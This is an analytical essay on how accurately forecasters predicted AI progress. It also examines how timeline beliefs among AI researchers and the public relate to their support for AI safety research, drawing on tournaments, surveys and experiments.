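The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a larger test in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the relevant subjects and some of them superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the questions were about AI benchmarks.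 These are the average chances that each group had given to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. An event with an 8.6% chance happens about one time in twelve, so the gold medal alone doesn't prove the experts wrong. The four outcomes are not independent, since better language models raise all four scores at once, so it is fairer to count them as one big surprise than as four. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

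The experts were less surprised by AI progress than the superforecasters, which matters because people who understand AI are best placed to work on its safety. Across all 38 questions, including those on climate and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue.

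### After the surprises

Many people who had seen these results still underestimated AI. The institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) that recent scores suggested its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

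That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small test. A reader noted in a comment on the article that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they underestimated the result by about three.

The panel made a similar error on a broader measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert expected the longest time achieved by any model to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update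 Their AI Timelines*.

Forecasters who expected fast progress also underestimated it. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He later joined the panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI reached 94% by September 2026. He says he guessed too low partly because progress sped up in 2024 and he chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, although when scores double at a steady rate, it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

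Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has forecast AI progress for years, published predictions for 2026 in mid-January. She wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* that by early March her forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete was clearly too cautious.

### Errors in the other direction

Other forecasts overestimated AI progress. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped create modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Elon Musk promised the same year that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. Radiologists are still employed, and no Tesla made the trip by that date.

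AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled forecasts, four of them misses, including Hinton's. The other misses were predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The only correct forecast was the Olympiad gold medal. But the site collects the most prominent predictions it can find, and people seldom get attention by predicting slow progress, so its hit rate cannot be typical.

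A better example of overestimation is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. Todd found a similar rule of thumb, that what AI company leaders said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

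A survey of 421 people around the start of 2025 may be the fairest test of those who expect AI soon. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
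| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks, with errors in both directions. Their largest errors were predicting about half the actual revenue and about three times the actual level of public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did. Together with the error on Cybench, this suggests that even people worried about AI underestimated some of its dangerous abilities.

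Forecasters widely underestimated AI progress, most of all on tasks done entirely on a computer, where a machine or an examiner can check the answer. But scores on misleading images improved more slowly than Steinhardt's forecasters expected. The boldest claims about jobs and driving proved wrong, and Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far. A radiologist's job, for example, includes much more than reading scans, and hospitals and regulators take time to change. Revenue is a partial exception to this pattern, because customers were paying for AI much sooner than almost anyone predicted.

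AI's progress at forecasting has itself been easy to underestimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a disagreement over when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver said 10–15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a competition in predicting news events, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Silver's range already looks much too long, though one tournament doesn't settle the disagreement.

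The largest errors are in forecasts made between 2021 and 2025, but much of the neglect of safety work came earlier, which makes it harder to attribute to those errors. Patrick Levermore (2023) revisited a 2016 survey in which AI researchers had predicted when AI would manage various narrow tasks. By his count, they had expected AI to reach nine of the milestones by early 2023, and it had reached ten. He also found that their forecasts would have been less accurate if all their predicted waiting times had been one and a half times longer or shorter. He relied on his own judgment of whether AI had met each milestone, and companies may have met some privately. Still, this is the best available check on what researchers believed in 2016, and it provides no evidence that they generally underestimated near-term progress.

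### Changed minds and measured errors

Researchers might have been right about the next seven years and badly wrong about HLMI, but nobody can score their HLMI forecasts yet. Even the arrival of HLMI would at first provide only limited evidence about their accuracy. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 also gives it some chance of arriving by 2035, so its arrival in 2035 would make that forecast look poor without refuting it. Judging whether a forecaster's probabilities are sound takes many resolved forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the field lacks them in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND.

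People may also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. One question in the 2022 tournament, due to resolve in 2030, depends on whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. The institute's newer panel has a stricter test. A commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost. The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

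People's changes to their forecasts can be observed now, but they don't measure how wrong the earlier forecasts were, because HLMI has not yet arrived. The median HLMI date in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) was 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. Forecasts have also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the combined date given by 49 researchers moved from 2062 in a 2016 survey to 2076 in 2019, though the change was not statistically significant in so small a group. If every revision measured an error, the first would show that researchers' earlier dates had been too late, and the second that they had been too early.

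In her 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and then worked out when developers could afford that much. Her central date fell in the 2050s, and by 2022 she had brought it forward to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* praises many of her assumptions, which later data could test, but calls her conclusion twenty years too late. Those twenty years are the gap between her date and what other forecasters now believe, so hers may yet turn out to be closer if they are wrong.

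A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters have been slow to react, because someone who expects to bring a date forward next year ought to bring it forward today. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours found that all five kinds of expert it reviewed had shortened their estimates in recent years, although it did not think any of the forecasts especially reliable. Sarma and colleagues argue that agreement across different methods strengthens the evidence, although the agreement counts for less because the forecasters had all been watching the same AI systems improve.

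### When a wrong date changes the decision

Suppose someone thinks dangerous AI is 25 years away when it is really 15 years away. If making it safe takes 30 years, work should start today on either timeline. If it takes 10 years, work can wait a while on either timeline. The error wrongly makes waiting look reasonable only if the work takes between 15 and 25 years.

The median date of 2050 may prove far too late, but it was never by itself a good reason to wait, because the forecasts also allowed for AGI arriving earlier. The institute's median expert put an 80% chance on AGI arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance on it arriving by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039, though this is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

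The error matters more for people who think the chance is close to zero. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030 at 1%, while domain experts put it at 9%. Someone planning only as far as 2030 could reasonably have ignored a 1% chance, but a 9% chance would have been much harder to ignore.

The tournament also gives some indirect evidence on whether people who forecast poorly are less concerned about risk. The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how large they thought the long-term risks were. But its accuracy scores covered climate technology and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so this only loosely tests whether underestimating AI makes people worry less about it. Sarma and colleagues point out that two officials who accept the same forecast may still act differently, because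 they have different aims, constraints and attitudes to risk. They add that defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 and did nothing must therefore have had another reason, which a better forecast might not have changed.

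## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

In several surveys, AI researchers have estimated when human-level machines will arrive and said how much priority society should give to safety research. Support for safety research grew most while the expected dates hardly changed, and grew very little when they moved 18 years earlier. If doubt that such machines were near had been the main obstacle, support should have grown as the dates came nearer, and grown most when they moved most.

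AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four of these surveys, each sent to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 results and compares them with those from 2022. AI Impacts ran the most recent survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian news site, summarised the results. A separate team surveyed a similar group in 2019. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports their views on safety, and a companion paper by Zhang and colleagues covers their forecasts.

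| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Want safety research to have more priority | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 47% | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 2060 (easier definition) | 68% (safety defined differently) | 2% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 2060 | slightly under 70% | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 70% | 5% |
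| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 72% | 10% (different question) |

### More support without nearer dates

Between 2016 and 2022, the share of researchers who wanted more priority for safety research rose by about 20 percentage points, while the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year. The 2016 survey was small, but sampling error of about five points either way can't account for the rise.

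According to the 2019 results, most of the rise happened in the first three years, but those results are hard to compare with the others. AI Impacts, in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), noted that Zhang's team had reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. The team asked most respondents when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, rather than all tasks, better than the median person paid to do them. That is an easier target, so researchers whose expectations hadn't changed should have given an earlier date. Respondents gave about the same date, so their expectations may have moved slightly later. The team also described safety differently, so the 68% and the 47% are answers to somewhat different questions.

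These problems matter less than they might, because AI Impacts asked the same safety question in its own 2016 and 2022 surveys. The rise is just as large if we leave out 2019.

Researchers' estimates of an early arrival fit the doubt explanation even less well. In 2016 researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and in 2022 they gave the same chance by 2029. They had become less inclined to expect HLMI by 2025, even though their support for safety research had grown.

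The forecast date for HLMI stayed about the same between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to about 37. This may account for some of the rise in support. But the wait fell by another 13 years between 2022 and 2023, and support hardly changed.

Support may have risen because researchers were responding to what AI would soon be able to do, whatever they thought about HLMI. In 2019 they expected 13 of 18 narrower milestones to arrive earlier than researchers had expected in 2016. For example, the date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. The dates moved earlier even though Zhang's team asked a stricter question, which was when somebody would achieve each milestone publicly, while AI Impacts had asked only when it would be feasible. Between 2022 and 2023, by contrast, the dates for 32 tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Support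 also rose a lot in the first period and only slightly in the second, which would fit a weaker version of the doubt explanation, in which people neglect safety because they underestimate the next decade or so. This pattern rests on only two comparisons, and whether the changes between 2016 and 2019 were statistically significant depends on the test.

Researchers may also have been thinking of harms that don't require HLMI. Zhang's team asked them how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems over the next ten years. They gave the highest ratings to bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. They rated making AI safe, trustworthy and in line with human values as less important than the American public did. The year before the survey, more than 3,000 Google employees had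 signed a petition against the company's work on a military AI project. If researchers had such harms in mind when they asked for more safety research, their timelines for HLMI would have had little effect on their answers.

A third possibility is that few researchers changed their minds. AI Impacts surveyed mostly different people each time, and about half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less. Newcomers who were already more sympathetic to safety could have raised the average even if every researcher from 2016 kept the same opinion.

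### Nearer dates with little more support

The biggest change in dates came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047, and the share who wanted more priority for safety research rose slightly, to 70%. By December 2024 the date was 2042 and the share was 72%. With samples of this size, a difference of two or three points between surveys could easily be due to chance.

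The change in dates may be an accident of how AI Impacts asked the question, since researchers give very different dates depending on the wording. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half of them for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years away. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within certain numbers of years, and their answers implied 34 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes an even larger difference. Researchers put the automation of every occupation at 2116, almost seventy years after HLMI, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the published dates depend on several judgement calls about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves.

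Researchers did come to expect advanced AI sooner. Question wording doesn't explain the 13-year change, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of wordings in 2022 and 2023. Even the longer of the two estimates in 2023 was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022. The estimated date for automating all occupations also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. But rephrasing the question changed researchers' estimates by 17 years, so they may not have used those estimates to decide what to work on.

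Nearer predicted dates may still have affected support for safety research. By 2022 more than two thirds of researchers already wanted more of it, and the rest may have been the hardest to persuade. That share also counts "more" and "much more" together, so it wouldn't show whether supporters had come to feel more strongly.

A more serious problem is that AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise safety research relative to how much it does now. Suppose a researcher thinks society should spend $1 billion a year on it. She answers "more" if society spends $50 million, and still answers "more" if spending grows to $500 million. If she also comes to think that HLMI is near and that $5 billion would be appropriate, her answer stays the same, even though the amount she wants has gone up fivefold. So when safety work is growing, the share answering "more" may hold steady at 70% while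 researchers come to want more safety work than they did before. At least some researchers must have raised their targets, or the growth would have satisfied them and the share would have fallen (unless newcomers made up the difference). The flat result after 2022 is therefore weaker evidence against the doubt explanation than it looks. The earlier rise is also more impressive, because support increased even though researchers were comparing what they wanted with a larger amount of work.

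AI Impacts also asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. The answers to this question don't depend on how much safety work is going on. In 2023, 38% preferred faster progress and 35% preferred slower. Opinion moved slightly towards caution in 2024, as forecast dates came nearer: both shares were 34%, and the share who preferred "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since the two surveys asked different questions, but opinion may also have shifted a good deal since the end of 2024, when AI Impacts last asked.

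### Sooner, but not more dangerous

If the doubt explanation is right, researchers should worry more when they forecast earlier dates. On at least one measure, they worried slightly less in 2023 than in 2022. The average chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. AI Impacts separately asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was about 16% in both years, and the median was 5%.

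These questions have no deadline, however. For the question about extremely bad outcomes, AI Impacts told researchers to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and then asked how good or bad it would be in the long run. A researcher could move her forecast for HLMI from 2060 to 2047 and keep the same answer, because the same catastrophe would come sooner. Her estimate of the risk over the next 25 years ought to have risen, but AI Impacts didn't ask for that. The results therefore show that researchers don't automatically think AI more dangerous overall when they expect it sooner, but not how their estimates of near-term risk changed.

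In Charles Jones's model of safety spending, the total risk matters much more than the date. If researchers reasoned in roughly this way, expecting HLMI 13 years sooner, with the same total risk, would have given them only a modest reason to ask for more safety work.

By the end of 2024 researchers had become somewhat more worried. The median answer to the extinction question rose from 5% to 10%, although the average rose only from about 16% to 18%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The 10% is not strictly comparable with the earlier medians in the table, which come from the question about extremely bad outcomes. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods notes that four differently worded questions about such outcomes gave similar medians in 2023.

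A rough calculation from the 2016 survey suggests that researchers did not doubt AI enough to justify the small amount of safety work at the time. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI arriving within nine years, and the median researcher gave it a 5% chance of turning out extremely badly. Multiplying the two gives a 0.5% risk from HLMI arriving within those nine years. In Jones's model, a 0.5% risk of extinction over ten years would justify spending 8.3% of GDP on safety. Yet fewer than half of the researchers wanted more safety work.

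This calculation is fragile because AI Impacts averaged everybody's probabilities, so a minority who expected HLMI very soon could account for most of the 10%. If the typical researcher gave it a 2% chance, the risk would be only 0.1%, and at that level Jones's model recommends spending nothing. Many of the researchers may therefore have had forecasts too low to justify a lot of safety work, even though the average was high enough.

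### Important, difficult and not more valuable to work on

Researchers could say they wanted society to do more safety research without saying what they would cut to fund it or whether they would do any of it themselves. Zhang's team did ask researchers what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Those answers are hypothetical too, but unlike support for more safety research, they involve personal sacrifice.

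AI Impacts came closest to asking about a trade-off in its survey questions on alignment. It summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for, not what they wanted. It then asked how important and how difficult this problem was, and how valuable it was to work on it at the time compared with other problems in AI.

The share of researchers who called the problem important or among the most important in the field rose from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023. The share who thought it harder than other problems in AI rose from 33% to 57%. But in 2016, 63% thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems, and about 8% thought it more valuable. In 2023, researchers still did not generally think it more valuable.

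This looks like good evidence that researchers believed early work was useless. The obvious reason not to prioritize an important and difficult problem is that working on it now won't help much. A researcher might think, for instance, that it's impossible to align a kind of machine that nobody has designed yet.

The question doesn't separate this belief from doubt that HLMI is near, though. A researcher who thinks HLMI is fifty years away could also say that alignment is important but not something to work on today, and Andrew Ng's remark about Mars combined the two. The change in forecasts helps a little to distinguish them. If distance had been the main objection, researchers should have rated alignment as more valuable to work on once the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer, perhaps more valuable than most other problems. They did not do so in 2023, which suggests that at least some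 of them had a different objection.

"Not more valuable" also covers the 28% of researchers in 2016 who thought alignment was as valuable to work on as other problems in AI. They were not dismissing it, but AI has hundreds of open problems, and a researcher who gave each the same attention would give alignment very little.

### Optimists who want more safety research

In a 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and 70% wanted more safety research. If both figures hold for the whole group, at least 38% of researchers held both views, because the two shares add up to 138%. This overlap is evidence against the idea that optimism about outcomes explains the neglect. Almost half of the optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

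The 68% is also too high as an estimate of optimism about outcomes, since some researchers may have been hopeful only because they expected others to do the safety work. AI Impacts didn't ask what researchers would expect if nobody did that work.

Changes in optimism don't explain changes in support either. The median chance researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 5% in 2016 to 2% in 2019, yet a larger share of them wanted safety to get more priority. Optimism fits better with the low rank they gave to alignment. Someone who sees a 5% chance of disaster might sincerely want more people to work on preventing it, but still prefer to work on something else herself.

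The surveys offer slight evidence that researchers' silence contributed to the neglect of AI safety work. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% of researchers answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Yet 58% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Many researchers thus seem to have had a concern that many of their colleagues would attribute to misunderstanding, and they might well have kept quiet about it. The evidence is only suggestive, because "people" could mean members of the public who fear the kind of robots seen in films, and researchers can dismiss those fears while having more careful ones of their own.

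These surveys provide little evidence about racing. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in universities, and AI Impacts thought that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in 2024, since those companies now publish less at the conferences it recruits from. When it asked about the speed of progress, it told researchers to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes the main reason a company has for not slowing down, so a researcher could prefer slower progress on those terms and still work at a company that is trying to be first.

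### What separates the worried from the unworried

Testing whether the researchers who expect AI soon are the ones who worry about it requires comparing individual researchers, because comparing averages from different years can't show who holds both views.

Severin Field surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that many, although highly skilled in machine learning, had had little contact with the basic ideas of AI safety. Those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Field concluded that this gap in knowledge appeared to significantly influence how experts judge the risk.

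If Field is right, some of the neglect occurred because researchers had not encountered the arguments, and better forecasts would not have helped them much. But concern could also lead people to the arguments, since those who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and those who find the idea absurd soon stop reading. People who know the safety literature may also expect AI sooner, in which case timelines could explain part of the difference.

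AI Impacts has similar data on how much researchers had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. In a table in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 71% of those who had thought about it a lot gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought about it little. The 71% must be wrong, because the same paper gives the first group a median of 5%. Two numbers in the table were probably swapped, and the correct figure is probably 41%, which also fits the 38% for all respondents. On the extinction question, the median was 9% for the first group and 5% for the second. Thinking about the subject therefore goes with somewhat more worry, but the difference is much smaller than the printed table suggests. With the same correction, the first group was also slightly more likely to see a good chance of an extremely good outcome.

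Even researchers who take extinction seriously may think more often about other risks. Portfolio.hu mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. In the AI Impacts survey of 2024, 83% thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. These differences are more about which risks come to mind than about what researchers believe, since a researcher can give AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

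Comparing regions gives a rough test of whether researchers with shorter timelines are more worried about AI. In 2016, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected it in 74. The gap was smaller by 2023, but the Asian group still expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. The Asian group's median answer to the extinction question was higher, at 10% against 5% for North Americans. But both groups gave a median 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, and the Asian group gave a higher chance to an extremely good outcome (15% against 10%) and a lower chance to a moderately bad one (10% against 15%). The group that expected HLMI sooner was, if anything, more hopeful about its effects, though where people studied is connected with much besides their timelines.

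## What the public believes, and what happens when people are told AI is near

The American public has expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much sooner than even the researchers who had studied in Asia. In 2018 the public's combined forecast put HLMI about eight years away. Voters don't do safety research, but they can punish politicians for neglecting it. If they failed to do so because they underestimated AI, we would expect their forecast to have been much later.

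### An early date and a low rank

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, and asked how likely it was to exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. They also combined the answers using the method Grace and colleagues had used for AI researchers. The public gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2026, while the researchers gave it a 50% chance by 2061.

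The survey also covered 15 global risks. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, respondents gave harmful consequences of AI an average likelihood of 45%, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest. Natural disasters got 69% and cyber attacks 68%. AI also had the second-lowest score for impact, just above failure to address climate change.

Optimism doesn't explain this low ranking. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that 34% of respondents expected HLMI to be harmful on balance, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad and might lead to human extinction. Just over a quarter expected it to do good.

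If people meant what they said, doubt about AI doesn't explain the ranking either. Someone who gives HLMI a 54% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 2% chance of causing extinction if it does, implicitly puts the risk of extinction at about 1%. In Charles Jones's model, a risk that high justifies heavy spending on safety. The American public therefore looks like a counterexample to the claim that people neglect AI safety only when they have doubts about AI. HLMI has not yet arrived, so the public's predicted date of 2026 was not too late.

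But people may have understood the question loosely. Zhang and Dafoe's definition of HLMI was easier to meet than the one researchers had been given. They thought this couldn't explain so large a gap in dates, and pointed to a 2017 pilot survey in which the public gave a 44% chance by 2027. They described the pilot as using the researchers' definition, but its wording referred to systems with "the intelligence of an average human being". That is also easier to meet, so the pilot doesn't rule out the easier definition as the explanation. In another survey they cite, by Toby Walsh, the median date non-experts gave for a 50% chance was 2039. That is 22 years earlier than the experts' date in the same study, but 13 years later than the American public's date.

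A guess near 50% can also mean "I don't know". An experiment in the same survey suggests that many respondents had no firm sense of timing. Zhang and Dafoe asked whether AI and automation would create more jobs than they destroyed, and randomly assigned each respondent a period of 10 years, 20 years, 50 years or none. The answers were about the same in all four groups, and about a quarter of people said they didn't know. Someone who really expected HLMI to become much more likely between 2028 and 2068 would probably have expected its effect on jobs to change too. The HLMI answers did rise with time, but each person answered for all three periods and could see that the later numbers should be higher.

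The survey is therefore weak evidence that Americans firmly believed HLMI was near, but it is better evidence against the doubt explanation, which holds only if they firmly believed HLMI was far away.

### Most Swedes said never

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) found much more doubt in Sweden. The three sociologists invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, of whom 1,026 replied between June and October 2024. Of those who answered the question, 72% said AI would never lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as people, and 13% expected such machines within ten years. The sociologists warned that the public's doubts "might lead to underinvestment in long-term safety measures".

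That is close to the doubt explanation, but they offered it as something for policymakers to consider. They did not ask how much respondents wanted spent on safety, so the survey can't show whether the doubters wanted less spending.

The form of the question probably made Swedes look more doubtful than they were. They had to choose between "will" and "will not", so someone who saw a 40% chance would have counted as a doubter. The question also covered every type of job, and AI researchers gave much later dates when asked about occupations instead of tasks. Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have had a similar effect.

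More Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34%) than expected machines that could do every job (28%). These answers can be consistent, since a superintelligence might escape control without being able to do physical work such as cutting hair. Some people therefore doubt one kind of advanced AI without doubting the danger. A third of the population is a large potential constituency for safety work, although only about one respondent in ten expected uncontrollable superintelligence within ten years.

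### Telling people a date

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date for transformative AI changes people's minds. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. One group read that transformative AI would arrive and threaten jobs in 2026, another read 2030, and a third read 2060. The control group saw no date. The texts described experts' predictions that machine learning and robotics could replace workers such as software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses.

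Participants then answered questions about:

- when machines would automate their own jobs and other people's, and how confident they were in those estimates;
- how worried they were about job loss;
- whether they supported policies such as job retraining, a universal basic income, limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

The abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for basic income, retraining or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a forecast, they found that these participants were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group but no more supportive of the policies. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the increase in concern as modest.

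Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, participants who read it worried more about losing jobs within the next decade than those who read the 2026 forecast. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the distant forecast more credible. The result may also be due to chance, because the researchers tested three forecasts against several outcomes, and one odd result among so many comparisons would not be surprising.

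The experiment was large enough to detect big effects but could easily have missed small ones. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. If half the control group supported a policy, the experiment would have had about an 80% chance of detecting an eight-percentage-point increase in support from a forecast, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a four-point increase.

A more serious problem for testing the doubt explanation is that the forecasts barely changed participants' estimates of when automation would arrive, so we can't learn from this experiment what happens when people stop doubting. Some may have learned little from the earliest forecast, since the public's estimate in Zhang's earlier survey was already 2026. Menon and Zhang did show that a short text about expert predictions does little to shift people's expectations, which is discouraging for anyone hoping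 to end the neglect of AI safety by publicising shorter timelines.

The pooled result is more informative, because concern rose but support for the policies did not. This suggests that people can become more worried about AI without becoming more supportive of action. But the policies were mostly about jobs. Someone alarmed by AI might want the government to test powerful models and still oppose a basic income. More money for AI research could even speed up the technology. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about support for safety policy.

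### An evening at Harvard

Another study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after hearing an argument about the danger of AI. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard on March 11, 2026, for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed objections for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took audience questions.

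In the surveys, people chose one of seven ranges for how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because the median moved only from one range to the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

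People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

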